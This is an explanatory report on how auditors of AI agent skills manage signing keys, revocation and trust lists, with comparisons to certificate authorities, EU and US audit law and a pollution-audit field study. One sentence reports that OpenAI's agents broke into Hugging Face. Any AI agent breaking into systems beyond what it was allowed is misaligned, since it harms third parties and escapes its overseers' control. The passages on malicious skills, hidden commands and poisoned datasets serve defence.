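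The auditor has to check the log entries itself, because nobody else knows which audits it performed. Sigstore's *Security model* says that Fulcio does not monitor the log for its users, and that misbehaviour may go unnoticed if no outsider monitors it. Trail of Bits' *Catching malicious package releases using a transparency log* (2025) describes work to make rekor-monitor ready for production. This program alerts people when somebody signs in their name. A firm that issues hundreds of verdicts a day would soon be annoyed by an alert for every signature, so its monitor should compare each entry with the firm's audit records and send an alert only when there is no matching audit. The monitor should also run outside the signing system, because an intruder there could otherwise turn it off.

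The monitor has to cover every log that relying parties accept. Sigstore has a second version of Rekor in production but has not yet made it the default for signing, so an auditor that monitors only the default log could miss a forgery recorded in the other.

Relying parties such as the wholesaler should refuse approvals that are not in the log and heed warnings that a log has shown different contents to different people. A large registry could also watch for unusual activity, such as an auditor approving a hundred skills at three in the morning. None of these measures prevents the first load of a falsely approved skill, which may happen seconds after the log accepts the entry, so the waiting period suggested after the Trivy attack is still useful.

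### A key plan for a small auditor

The following plan combines these measures for an auditing firm of about ten people. It is not a published standard, and the numbers without a source above are judgements.

| Part | What the firm does | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Root | Three people keep one key each on hardware tokens in three places; any two can sign a new key list | Two holders collude, or somebody coerces them |
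| Daily keys for full reviews | Each reviewer has a key on a token; two reviewers sign every verdict | Both miss the same hidden command |
| Daily key for automated scans | A cloud key service signs; the firm replaces the key automatically every month | An intruder uses the service until somebody notices |
| Limited scope | The key list states which kind of verdict each key may sign | A thief forges verdicts of that kind |
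| Expiry | Approvals last 90 days, the timestamp one day and the root file two years | A thief acts within those periods |
| Monitoring | A separate system compares the public log with audit records every hour, and warns two people about unmatched entries and overdue keys | Agents load a forgery within the first hour |
| Records | The firm stores signing logs away from the signing system, for each key's life plus two years | An intruder alters the logs before the firm copies them |
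| Rehearsals | Once a year the firm replaces a root key, practises losing a token and contacts customers by the out-of-band route | Customers ignore the real message |

The wholesaler would enter the three root keys on its trust list once, from a source it already trusts, such as an annex to its contract with the firm. It should never take them from the file that arrives with an attestation because, as Quarry Systems points out, a forger would include his own key and a matching signature in that file.

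The firm could use Sigstore for its scan results instead of the cloud key service. It would no longer have to replace a key every month, but it would have to protect an account or an automated process. The root could still specify which account is trusted, since Sigstore's documentation cites a proposal for listing Sigstore identities in The Update Framework.

The rehearsals should include a test machine that still has the firm's oldest root file, because a replacement can work for recent customers but fail for earlier ones. Microsoft stopped replacing keys after one bad replacement caused an outage, rather than risk another. Using a test machine lets a firm find and fix such a fault without cutting off its customers.

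If ten people can't manage all of this, the offline root and the hourly comparison should come first. The firm may not know that it needs to replace a key unless it runs the comparison, and it needs the root to replace the key safely.

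## What happens to earlier approvals when a key is revoked?

After the security firm replaces a stolen key, the approvals signed with the old key are still in circulation. Most are genuine, and the invoice skill's approval may be one of these. The wholesaler has to decide whether its agent can keep using the skill.

### One approval, one key or one auditor

*Revocation* is a declaration that an attestation, key or auditor should no longer be trusted. Its effect depends on which of the three is revoked.

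| What the firm or the wholesaler revokes | When it fits | What the wholesaler's software then refuses |
|---|---|---|
| One attestation | A reviewer missed a hidden command in one skill | That skill, unless another approval covers it |
| One key | Someone copied the key or misused the device that holds it | Everything the key signed, except approvals that provably predate the compromise |
| One auditor | The firm sold verdicts, or cannot account for any of its keys | Everything the firm has signed or will sign, under any key |

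A retired key needs different treatment from a stolen one. Quarry Systems tells operators to keep an old key in the published list, with an end date, after a routine rotation so that people can still verify what it signed. If the security firm deleted the old key, the wholesaler's software would reject valid approvals.

### Proof of when a signature existed

The firm wants to cancel only the approvals signed with the key after the theft. Since a thief can backdate forged approvals, the date of each approval has to come from somebody who doesn't hold the key.

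A *trusted timestamp* is independent proof that a signature existed by a certain time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, set out the standard method, which would work like this for the security firm:

1. The firm signs an approval, computes the digest of the signature and sends that digest to a timestamp authority, a service that puts dates on digests.
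2. The authority adds the time from a reliable clock and signs the result with a key it uses for nothing else. It never sees the skill and gives no opinion on it.
3. The firm checks the reply and publishes it with the approval.
4. If the firm later revokes its key, the wholesaler's software checks the authority's signature, confirms that the timestamp belongs to this approval, and compares the time with the revocation date.

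An approval remains valid if its timestamp is earlier than the revocation date and falls within the key's normal validity period. Pinkas gives the same two conditions in *Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities*. A thief can also request a timestamp, but an honest authority will give him only the current time. The firm should therefore request each timestamp within minutes or hours of signing. If it signs in January but waits until June to request the timestamp, it can prove only that the signature existed in June.

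A transparency log can supply the date instead. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that services sign receipts for what AI agents ask them to do, and that the time when a public log accepted a receipt should determine whether it remains valid after the key is revoked. Figuera acknowledges that forgeries still pass if they reach the log after the theft but before the stated revocation time. An auditor can close that gap by setting the revocation time to the last moment when it knows the key was safe, rather than the day of the announcement.

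A public log can also expose forgeries that a private timestamp could leave hidden. A timestamping authority doesn't have to publish what it has dated, so a thief could copy the key in February, have forgeries timestamped that month, and release them in May. If relying parties accept only dates from a public log, the thief has to enter the forgeries there in February, where the firm's monitor could find them.

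Anyone who steals the timestamping authority's own key can backdate anything. Adams and colleagues conclude that nobody can then trust any timestamp made with that key, unless genuine and false timestamps can be told apart using the authority's records. They suggest getting timestamps from two authorities as another safeguard. If an authority retires an uncompromised key, its old timestamps stay valid, but they all become invalid if the administrator leaves the reason out of the revocation notice.

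### 1,500 approvals and one stolen key

In an invented example, the security firm has 1,500 approvals in use, all signed with one key. On 10 March the firm compares the public log with its audit files, examines the signing device, and finds nothing wrong. On 2 April it finds a forged approval. Of the 1,500 approvals, 1,200 have independent timestamps from before 10 March, and the other 300 are from after that date. The firm can re-audit 50 skills a day.

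The table shows disruption in skill-days, where one skill-day is one skill out of use for one day. The figures are based on the assumption that each day's batch of 50 returns to use at the end of that day.

| Policy | Backlog | Disruption | Forgeries that agents can still load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject all 1,500 | 30 days | 23,250 skill-days | None |
| Reject only the 300 | 6 days | 1,050 skill-days | None, if the key really was safe until 10 March |
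| Accept all 1,500 during the re-audit | 6 days if the firm starts with the 300; 30 days for everything | None | All of them, until the firm reaches each one |

Rejecting everything makes the backlog five times as long but causes 22 times the disruption, because more skills are waiting and each waits longer on average.

Accepting all earlier approvals avoids disruption but lets agents keep loading falsely approved skills. The earlier exposure example assumed they did so 2,000 times an hour. If the firm re-audits the 300 first and removes forgeries at a steady rate over the six days, agents will load forgeries another 144,000 times. If it re-audits all 1,500 in random order, they will load them another 720,000 times.

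Rejecting only the 300 is the best of these policies when the firm has good evidence for its date. Accepting doubtful approvals makes sense only when losing the skill would be more dangerous than running one with a forged approval, which might be true of a skill that warns hospital staff about drug interactions. Even then, the hospital should cut the agent's permissions to the minimum.

The firm can often shorten the six days. A thief with a copied key can sign approvals but can't use the key to add audit files to the firm's archive. If the firm finds audit files for 280 of the 300 approvals, it can re-sign those verdicts with its new key the same day and investigate the other 20. This is safe only if the intruder could not reach the archive and did not tamper with the audits. The firm should also re-sign the 1,200 older approvals, since some customers' software will reject everything signed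 with a revoked key, regardless of timestamp.

Hardware-backed audits allow less of this sorting. *Attestable Audit* (2026) describes a way to certify private software without revealing it, using reports from secure hardware. If the hardware's maker revokes a version of its underlying software, every certificate issued under that version fails, and the operator has to run the audit again on a repaired machine. Repeating the audit is acceptable when it is a program, but would be much harder to accept if it had taken people several weeks.

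### When nobody knows when the theft began

The firm may not know when the key was compromised. A forgery found on 2 April proves that the compromise had begun by the time the forgery was signed, but not how much earlier. Microsoft's logs, for example, could not show when the group Storm-0558 had obtained the key it used.

Without a safe date, all 1,500 approvals are in doubt, including those with timestamps, because a timestamp proves when someone made a signature but not who made it.

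The firm can still try to narrow the period. In the example, it issued 300 approvals in 23 days, or about 13 a day. If the rate was similar earlier in the year, moving the safe date back by a week adds about 90 approvals and a little under two days of re-auditing. A firm that is unsure whether to use 3 March or 10 March should therefore choose 3 March, because the extra re-auditing takes so little time.

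Monthly rotation also limits how many approvals a stolen key puts in doubt. If each key signs for only one month and the firm doesn't know when the theft happened, it has about 390 approvals to re-audit, which is eight days' work. This holds only if the firm can show that the thief did not get the other keys. If the wholesaler's policy requires only one signature, approvals that a second listed auditor has signed independently can stay in use. The firm should re-audit the rest in order of the harm they could do, starting with skills that can move money or read passwords.

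### Article 36 of the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities designate organisations, called *notified bodies*, to assess high-risk AI systems. Article 36 sets out what happens to the certificates a notified body has issued when its designation changes.

| What happens to the notified body | When its certificates stay valid | Time limits |
|---|---|---|
| It decides to stop assessing | Another notified body confirms in writing that it will take responsibility | A year's notice of a planned closure; certificates can last nine months after it, and the new body must finish a full assessment by then |
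| The authority suspends or restricts its designation | Either the authority confirms that the affected certificates pose no risk to health, safety or fundamental rights and sets a timetable for remedies, or it confirms that the body will not issue, amend or reissue relevant certificates in the meantime and states whether the body can still monitor existing ones | One month to confirm that there is no risk; if the body cannot monitor, the AI system's provider has three months to confirm in writing that another qualified body has temporarily taken over |
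| The authority withdraws its designation | The authority in the provider's country confirms that the systems pose no risk, and another notified body accepts immediate responsibility in writing | Nine months; the new body must finish its assessment within 12 months of the withdrawal; the authority in the provider's country may extend validity by three months at a time, up to 12 months in total |

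After a suspension, restriction or withdrawal, the notified body has 10 days to tell the providers it certified. The authority must assess the effect on existing certificates and report within three months of notifying the change. It must also order the body to suspend or withdraw any certificates that were "unduly issued", within a reasonable period it sets. The grace periods in the last two rows don't apply to those certificates.

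Article 36 has applied since 2 August 2025. The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation 2026/1744, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amendment left Article 36 unchanged, since the final text from the Council of the EU goes straight from changes to Article 30 to changes to Article 40. But the amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system, so the rules on certificates will have little practical effect before then.

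Under Article 36, old certificates can stay valid if somebody checks for danger and somebody competent takes responsibility for them. This is reasonable when an auditor has lost its independence or its best staff, but it is too slow for a stolen key. At 2,000 loads an hour, agents could load forged approvals 480,000 times in the 10 days that a notified body has to inform its customers. Article 36 also has no rule about signing dates or forged signatures. The idea of a successor is still worth copying, and the wholesaler could agree in advance that a second auditor will take over the first one's approvals.

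### How a revocation reaches relying parties

Nikon discovered in 2025 that people may not notice when certificates are revoked. Its Z6 III camera could sign photographs under C2PA, an industry standard for recording where an image came from, not whether it is safe. A photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that the camera would also sign images it had not taken, including one made by AI. The problem was a flaw in how the camera worked, and there was no report of a stolen key.

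Nikon suspended the service in early September, about a week after launching it. It then emailed customers that it would invalidate every certificate issued up to the suspension, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed* also reports that Nikon confirmed the revocation. Honest photographers therefore lost their proof of provenance too. Revoking only some certificates would have been difficult, since the flaw was presumably there from the launch and no earlier cutoff date would have been safe.

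Tools for checking C2PA images did not look for revocations by default, so they still showed Horshack's images as valid. The images failed when he turned the check on. Cameras that had not connected to Nikon's cloud service could also keep signing new pictures. Nikon could not change the default in other developers' tools, and Horshack asked the developers of one tool to turn the revocation check on by default.

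The wholesaler's software therefore has to fetch revocations and act on them. In Rodriguez's design, each organisation that vouches for agents publishes a list of revoked keys at a fixed web address, and software checks the list before it accepts an attestation. Software for smart accounts can query a shared registry, as ERC-7484 requires. Figuera lets users keep a copy of his key list for 24 hours, so a revocation could take a day to reach them.

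An attacker who controls the connection can replay yesterday's list, which has a valid signature but lacks today's revocation. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* (2026), a design for controlling what AI agents do to computer systems, gives each signed update a higher number than the one before and limits how long software may use a saved copy. It also records which update the software used for each decision. After an incident, the wholesaler could use such a record to find the loads its software allowed before it received the revocation.

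A system without an internet connection can check approvals only against the information it already holds. *Vouchsafe* (2026) describes a method of checking identities offline from signed statements stored on the machine. Until the machine receives notice that a key has been compromised, it cannot tell the thief's signatures from the owner's. If the wholesaler runs an agent in a warehouse with no connection, someone has to bring it an updated revocation list, perhaps on a USB stick every Monday. The agent should stop loading skills when the list is more than, say, eight days old.

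### Refusing or allowing when nobody can check

Connected software faces the same choice for a few hours whenever the revocation service is down. If it refuses every skill, a fault at the auditor stops the wholesaler's work, and an attacker can cause the same stoppage by flooding the service with requests. If it allows every skill, an attacker can keep a revoked approval working for as long as he blocks the connection. Allowing every skill is more dangerous during a key theft, because the thief has an obvious reason to stop the software from learning of the revocation.

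The answer can depend on what the skill is able to do. *Sovereign Assurance Boundary* describes a system that refuses high-consequence actions when the software cannot get a fresh status. The wholesaler could sensibly refuse any skill that can make payments unless its status is less than an hour old, and let a skill that converts dates run on a saved status for up to a day. Skills it has never loaded can wait, since nobody depends on them yet.

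This causes little disruption if outages are short. A service that is unreachable 0.5% of the time is down for about 44 hours a year. A one-day allowance would cover nearly all of that for the harmless skills, unless a single outage lasted more than a day. For the payment skills, the wholesaler's staff would have to process some invoices by hand.

### What revocation cannot undo

A revocation prevents later loads but doesn't remove existing copies. In July 2026 a malicious skill on skills.sh passed 1.7 million installations. The platforms removed it within twelve hours of being told, but copies survived in other repositories, in directories that mirrored the listing, and on users' machines. Li and colleagues explain in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) that users copy a skill as a folder of files, and the framework has no way to send a revocation to those copies. OWASP's advice to check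 revocation status at every load therefore has to cover loads from the wholesaler's own disk.

Deleting the folder may not be enough either, because a skill can write instructions into the files that an agent reads at startup, and those instructions remain. *OBLIVION* (2026) compares this to Android apps that leave data on a phone after the owner uninstalls them. A skill can leave traces in helper files, memory entries, registry records and saved conversations, and an agent might rebuild a working skill from them.

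If the invoice skill turned out to be malicious, the wholesaler would have to stop the agent, remove the skill and everything it had written, restore the agent's memory from an earlier copy, and replace every password the agent could read. The wholesaler would also have to review the payments made while the skill was installed. Revoking the approval would not recover lost money or stolen data.

Training creates a longer-lasting problem. Suppose the wholesaler has fine-tuned a model on an approved dataset of old invoices, and the auditor then revokes the key behind that approval. Withdrawing the approval doesn't change the model's weights. The wholesaler should first have the dataset audited again, because a revoked key doesn't mean that the data is bad. The wholesaler can keep the model if the data is clean. If the data contains poisoned examples, the reliable remedy is to go back to a version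 of the model saved before the training and retrain without them, which for a large model could cost far more than the audit did. The wholesaler also needs records of which datasets went into which models, such as the training claims that Tan and colleagues propose.

### Who may revoke, and how to stop false revocations

Revocation must be quick in an emergency but hard to abuse, and these aims conflict. In *Vouchsafe*, the owner of a compromised key can end its authority by signing a "burn" statement. The thief can sign one too, and nobody can reverse it. The harm is limited because the owner of a stolen key wants it to stop working anyway. But the thief chooses when that happens, and the owner must then persuade every relying party to accept a new identity.

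An auditor with offline root keys can recover more easily. Reviewers should be able to withdraw individual approvals with the keys they use every day, so that they can correct mistakes within minutes. Revoking a whole key, or setting the revocation date, should require two root key holders. Otherwise, one person could move the date back three years and cancel three years of good approvals with one edit.

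Outsiders may know about a problem before the auditor does. *TessIndex* (2026) proposes a registry of AI agents' capabilities in which owners can delete their entries. The registry can also deactivate an entry when its own verifiers find malicious behaviour or when it has validated a user's report, and it can keep the history for later disputes. Validating reports first stops a competitor from disabling a good skill with a complaint, but a bad skill stays available while the registry investigates.

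A temporary hold would reduce that delay. Any listed auditor could suspend a skill for 24 hours by giving a reason, and the suspension would then lapse unless a second auditor had confirmed it. The registry would have to refuse repeated holds from the same auditor on the same grounds, or a thief with one stolen key could keep a skill suspended indefinitely.

Auditors can also misuse revocation to protect themselves. A firm that carelessly approved a harmful skill might claim that a thief signed the approval. A log entry with a matching audit file would make that claim hard to believe. Adams and colleagues note that a policy can limit how long a signer has to report a compromised key. The limit helps decide who pays for the damage, but the wholesaler's software should still refuse the skill however late the report comes.

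The wholesaler can stop trusting an approval at any time, without anyone's permission, by adding a digest, a key or a whole firm to its own revoked set. A mistake there affects only its own agents. When a large registry does the same, it affects everyone who uses the registry, so the registry needs to take more care over its grounds for removing an auditor.

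## Who decides which auditors are trusted, and who can remove them?

The wholesaler can delete an auditor from its own trust list in a minute. Many small companies won't write their own list and will use one from the registry that supplies their skills or the maker of their agent software. The registry or software maker then decides whose approvals count and when to remove an auditor.

### Four ways to keep a trust list

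| Who decides | Who can add an auditor | Who can remove one, and how fast | Appeal | How someone could capture the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A platform, such as a skill registry or browser maker | The platform's staff | The same staff, within hours if users' software checks the list often | Whatever the platform chooses to offer | The platform may own an auditor, or prefer lenient ones |
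| A government | An official body, on application | Usually the same body, after weeks or months | A written reply, and usually the courts | The audited industry supplies the experts and lobbies over the criteria |
| Each user | The user | The user, at once, but only for itself | None; the auditor can only try to persuade the user | Most users keep the default list, so whoever writes it decides |
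| The auditors | Existing members, by vote | Existing members, as fast as they can hold a vote | To the other members | Members protect one another or keep out competitors |

Platforms already choose which auditors to trust for many users of skills. Vercel's directory, skills.sh, shows results from three security companies, and a user who prefers a fourth has to consult it separately. A platform can act quickly because it needs nobody's agreement, but it also has interests of its own. A registry with more approved skills attracts more users, which gives the platform a reason to favor auditors who approve a lot. Google decides which certificate authorities its Chrome browser accepts, and it also runs one.

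Letting users choose avoids that conflict, and ERC-7484, the Ethereum proposal described earlier, works this way. But most users lack the knowledge to choose an auditor, and news of a removal has to reach every user separately.

Auditors are probably the best judges of each other's technical work, but a club of auditors needs a strict rule for admitting members. If any one member could admit another, a thief with one stolen key could admit two invented auditors, sign with all three keys, and meet the wholesaler's threshold of three. Requiring a majority of members to approve each newcomer prevents this.

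The wholesaler can also accept only auditors that appear on both its own list and the registry's. Either the wholesaler or the registry can then remove an auditor alone, but both must agree to add one. This works well when an auditor's key is stolen, because the first removal protects the wholesaler, but a mistake by either can also stop the wholesaler's agent from loading skills. For frontier models, Brundage and colleagues propose a separate body to oversee the auditors, which would be closer to licensing.

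### What the law covers

Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws about AI auditors on 9 September 2026. *SB 813* (text reproduced by GovBuddy, 2026) creates an official designation, *independent verification organisation*, for auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a public register of AI auditors. Illinois's SB 315, now the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly), requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), no other AI law in the United States requires a third-party audit. The nearest equivalent in the EU is the AI Act's system of notified bodies.

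| Law | When it takes effect | Who chooses the auditor | Who can remove an auditor | Nearest rule to notice of a stolen key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The state must write its criteria and procedures by 1 January 2028 | A developer that wants an audit | The Government Operations Agency, under procedures it has yet to write | The agency must consider "lapses in cybersecurity" when it decides on suspension |
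| California AB 1405 | 1 January 2029 | The company being audited | The same agency, after written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal | The auditor has 90 days to correct its published details |
| Illinois SB 315 | 1 January 2028 for audits | The developer | The developer, by hiring someone else the next year | Developers have 72 hours to report serious incidents with their models |
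| EU AI Act | August 2025 for designation; December 2027 or later for most high-risk duties | The AI system's provider | The national authority, or the European Commission if the authority fails to act | Notified bodies must report circumstances that affect their designation |

California law, the EU's AI Act, and the Illinois provisions on audits and incident reports don't regulate auditors' signing keys or require auditors to report a stolen one. The AI Act comes closest, since it requires notified bodies to have suitable cybersecurity, and a stolen key would arguably affect a body's fitness for designation. But it sets no deadline for reporting a theft and doesn't require the body to tell the people who rely on its certificates.

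AB 1405 requires each audit report to include a statement, signed and dated by the auditor, that the audit followed the law. The law doesn't require a digital signature, so a handwritten one would presumably be enough. The register will publish each auditor's name, contact details and registration number, which anyone could copy onto a forged report.

The agency may write further regulations, so it could ask auditors to register their public keys. Software could then read the register as a trust list. But changes to the register would need a much shorter deadline than 90 days, because a thief could keep using a stolen key until its entry changed.

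The firm that approved the invoice skill may not have to register. AB 1405 covers audits of the controls that a company needs to comply with state law, and reading a skill for hidden commands probably falls outside that. SB 813 doesn't require anyone to hire a designated organisation. The Illinois audits cover only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

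Under AB 1405, anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the state's accountancy board investigates if the auditor is an accountant in good standing. The EU lets other countries object before an auditing body starts work. They have two weeks if the body holds an accreditation certificate and two months if it relies on other documents.

Illinois gives officials far fewer ways to check auditors. The audit provisions of SB 315 do not create a register of auditors, and the state receives the audit report with the developer's redactions. DLA Piper notes that no state body has an explicit right to see an unredacted copy. An official who suspected a careless audit might therefore be unable to read the passages that would confirm it.

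### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on controls for frontier AI. The National Law Review describes its four layers. A company monitors its models' abilities and behaviour, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then checks it too, and an independent board committee oversees both sets of reports.

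The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. It doesn't define who qualifies as an independent auditor or require companies to publish the reports, and it gives the government no role in approving auditors. Each company can therefore choose its auditor and replace one it finds too strict. The National Law Review's account of the one-page document mentions no rule about signing keys. The signatories suggest that turning the steps into law may make sense over time.

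California may settle some of these questions sooner. Newsom has asked a group of experts whether the state should require evaluators to work inside the companies that build the most powerful systems, and whether it should define an adequate audit. The group is due to report in November 2026, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

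### Would licensed auditors compete to be lenient?

SB 813 grew out of a more ambitious proposal by its sponsor, Fathom, a non-profit that works on AI governance. Under that proposal, the government decides what safety results it wants and licenses private organisations to check whether developers achieve them. Developers that choose to take part get some protection from lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University and Jack Clark of Anthropic described a similar scheme in 2023.

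One argument for relying on independent organisations is their expertise. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, argues that they can keep factual questions about a model separate from political ones about what to allow. Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, expects outside experts to adapt standards quickly as the technology changes. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, *SB 813* (2026), adds that developers keep most of their systems' workings secret, so the public has few other ways to judge them.

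Keller Scholl, in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, replies that developers will choose the quickest and cheapest of the licensed organisations, so an organisation that did more than the government's minimum would lose customers. His main example is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which also had government certification. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans, and if an agency refused the top rating, the bank could take its business to another.

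In many markets, buyers would object to lax inspection. Scholl points out that people who buy a building don't want it to burn down, so they want strict fire codes even if the builder doesn't. But much of the harm from an unsafe AI model could fall on people who never bought it. Some customers might even prefer a lightly checked model, because its developer could spend more on features.

Supporters answer that an organisation whose clients fall below the government's standard can lose its licence. SB 813 also forbids an organisation from accepting payment that depends on the result of its assessment.

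The ban on conditional payment doesn't prevent a developer from switching auditors the next year. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators say they have to be careful because they want companies to let them back in. The threat of losing a licence deters auditors only if officials discover bad audits soon enough. Scholl argues that rating agencies were penalised about a decade late and never heavily enough to threaten their survival, whereas they would have lost market share immediately if they had turned business away. A lenient auditor of AI models could look like a strict one for years, until a model it had approved did serious harm.

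The final law weakens Scholl's objection a little, because a certificate is worth less to a developer than under the original plan. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025), the first version gave developers immunity from civil claims over harm caused by a certified model. Under the law as passed, an audit is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. But the change also gives developers less reason to pay for an audit of any kind.

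BSA, a trade group for software companies, opposed the bill partly because it lacked adequate safeguards to ensure that the designated organisations were competent. BSA preferred that California rely on national and international accreditation. That would spare auditors a separate test in each state, but accreditation alone doesn't stop developers from choosing the most lenient accredited auditor.

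Scholl considers assigning auditors to companies at random as a remedy, but rejects this because it would remove the competition that is supposed to make the organisations improve their tests.

### Random assignment in Gujarat

Random assignment of auditors has been properly tested, though on factories. The Indian state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. The plants used to choose and pay these auditors themselves. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, reports a two-year test of a different system.

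Their sample was 473 plants in and around two cities, Ahmedabad and Surat. About half kept the old arrangement. For the other half, the researchers changed several things together:

1. They assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not pick a lenient one.
2. They paid auditors a fixed fee from a central fund.
3. They sent technical staff to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements, a procedure called *back-checking*.
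4. In the second year, they also paid auditors more if their readings matched the back-checks.

Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke. Back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false reading helps a plant most.

Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the standard. Their more honest audits led plants to cut pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction coming from the worst polluters.

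The experiment is strong evidence against letting companies choose and pay their own auditors. It cannot show how much each change contributed, because the treated plants received them all together. Pollution is also easier to measure than safety. A second team can check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but two competent auditors can disagree about whether a skill that copies a user's notes is dangerous.

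A skill registry could still copy most of the design. It could assign each new skill to a listed auditor at random, pay from a common fund, and send some skills to a second auditor without telling the first. It could also plant known malicious skills, say 100 per auditor each year. An auditor with the 7% miss rate measured for one scanner would approve about seven of these, so one that approved 30 would stand out before anyone was harmed.

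This also offers an answer to Scholl's worry about competition. The registry could send more work to the auditors whose verdicts are most often confirmed by back-checks, so auditors would compete on accuracy. It would have to limit each auditor's share of the work, for reasons given below.

Back-checks are more expensive for frontier models. Fully repeating one in ten of the most basic audits would add a tenth to the total cost, or $30,000 to $60,000 per audit based on estimates by Brundage and colleagues. Companies of this size can probably afford that. Finding enough qualified teams with no ties to the developer is harder.

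*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a central fund much like Gujarat's. The leading AI companies would each contribute perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI, which Koivula and Tlaie estimated at $10 million to $50 million. The fund would choose and pay the assessors, and rotate them so that none worked with the same company for too long. $10 million would pay for at least 16 basic audits. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooled payment, according to Jefferson Public Radio.

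A recent investigation illustrates the problem such a fund would address. The evaluator METR investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR also relied on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The company under investigation therefore supplied both the credits and the main tool, and it could decline to do so next time. This doesn't mean that METR's findings were wrong.

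### How browser makers remove an approver

Browser makers have the most experience of removing approvers. Each large one runs a *root programme* to decide which certificate authorities its software trusts. Certificate authorities must pay outside auditors to examine them every year, so the browser maker also has to decide whose audits to accept.

In 2016 Mozilla investigated WoSign, a Chinese certificate authority. The industry had agreed to stop issuing certificates based on SHA-1, an ageing hash function, from the start of that year, but WoSign had continued to issue them and backdated them to hide this. It had also bought another certificate authority, StartCom, without telling Mozilla.

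WoSign's auditor was the Hong Kong office of Ernst & Young, one of the world's largest accounting firms. Its audits missed several problems that Mozilla thought it should have found. On 24 October 2016, Mozilla announced that it would stop trusting new certificates from WoSign and StartCom and stop accepting audits from Ernst & Young Hong Kong.

The closest precedent for removing a careless auditor from a trust list is Mozilla's decision not to rely on reports from one Ernst & Young office. Mozilla could do this without any power to fine the firm or take away its licence. Certificate authorities elsewhere could continue to use other parts of Ernst & Young.

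Mozilla announced that it would refuse certificates from WoSign and StartCom dated after 21 October. That cutoff was three days before the announcement, although Mozilla had published its proposal a month earlier. The two companies wrote the dates on their certificates themselves, and WoSign had already falsified some. Mozilla therefore warned that if either company backdated certificates to get around the decision, it would immediately reject all certificates from both.

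Entrust, a much larger certificate authority based in North America, got far more warning. In March 2024 it found that it had issued thousands of certificates that broke industry rules. It was slow to revoke them and at first kept issuing more. On 27 June, Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing several years of similar failures and broken promises to improve. It eventually set the cutoff at 11 November, 137 days after the announcement. Mozilla followed in July with a cutoff at the end of November.

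Certificates issued before the cutoff kept working until they expired. Since a certificate could last at most 398 days, the last ones could stay in use for almost a year and a half after Google's announcement. Chrome judged a certificate's age by the dates in public certificate logs, so Entrust could not have avoided the cutoff by backdating new certificates. Companies could still trust Entrust inside their own networks by adding it manually.

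Entrust's customers could also replace their certificates without finding a new supplier themselves, because Entrust arranged to sell certificates issued by another authority, SSL.com, and later sold its public certificate business to a competitor, Sectigo.

Entrust would probably have had a fuller hearing if a government had licensed it. Root programmes discuss many of these cases in public, and Mozilla lets certificate authorities respond before it decides, but the programme offers no appeal to an outside body. But the browser makers acted on a pattern of small failures before any disaster occurred. An official who had to prove a specific violation might have waited longer.

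### When too many people depend on one auditor

Removing an auditor also harms its customers, so an auditor with many customers is harder to remove. Scholl notes that governments have avoided putting large accounting firms out of business because so few would be left. A firm that knows this has less to fear from doing poor work. Even DigiNotar, a fairly small company, briefly won an exemption from removal for its government certificates.

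As with a revoked key, disruption grows faster than the number of approvals involved. In another invented example, a large auditor is the only approver of 6,000 skills on a registry, and a small one is the only approver of 300. Together, the other auditors can re-audit 100 skills a day, and each batch returns to use at the end of the day.

| Removal | Backlog | Disruption |
|---|---|---|
| Small auditor, at once | 3 days | 600 skill-days |
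| Large auditor, at once | 60 days | 183,000 skill-days |
| Large auditor, at once, when half its skills already have a second approval | 30 days | 46,500 skill-days |
| Large auditor, after 90 days' notice | None, if the others start immediately | None |

The large auditor approved 20 times as many skills as the small one, but removing it causes 305 times the disruption. Registry operators deciding whether to remove the large auditor would be tempted to give it repeated chances.

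A 90-day notice period prevents disruption because the other auditors can finish reviewing the skills before the old approvals stop counting. During that time, agents will still load skills based on approvals from an auditor that the registry no longer trusts. The registry can reduce the danger by refusing the auditor's new approvals immediately and having the other auditors review the riskiest skills first. If approvals already expire after 90 days, as in the key plan for a small auditor, the registry only has to refuse new ones and wait for the old ones to expire.

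Replacement auditors have to be available before anyone needs them. A registry could pay a second auditor to keep enough spare staff to act as a successor, like the one Article 36 requires. The registry should also be wary of letting the remaining auditors clear the backlog at double speed, since they will miss more if they hurry.

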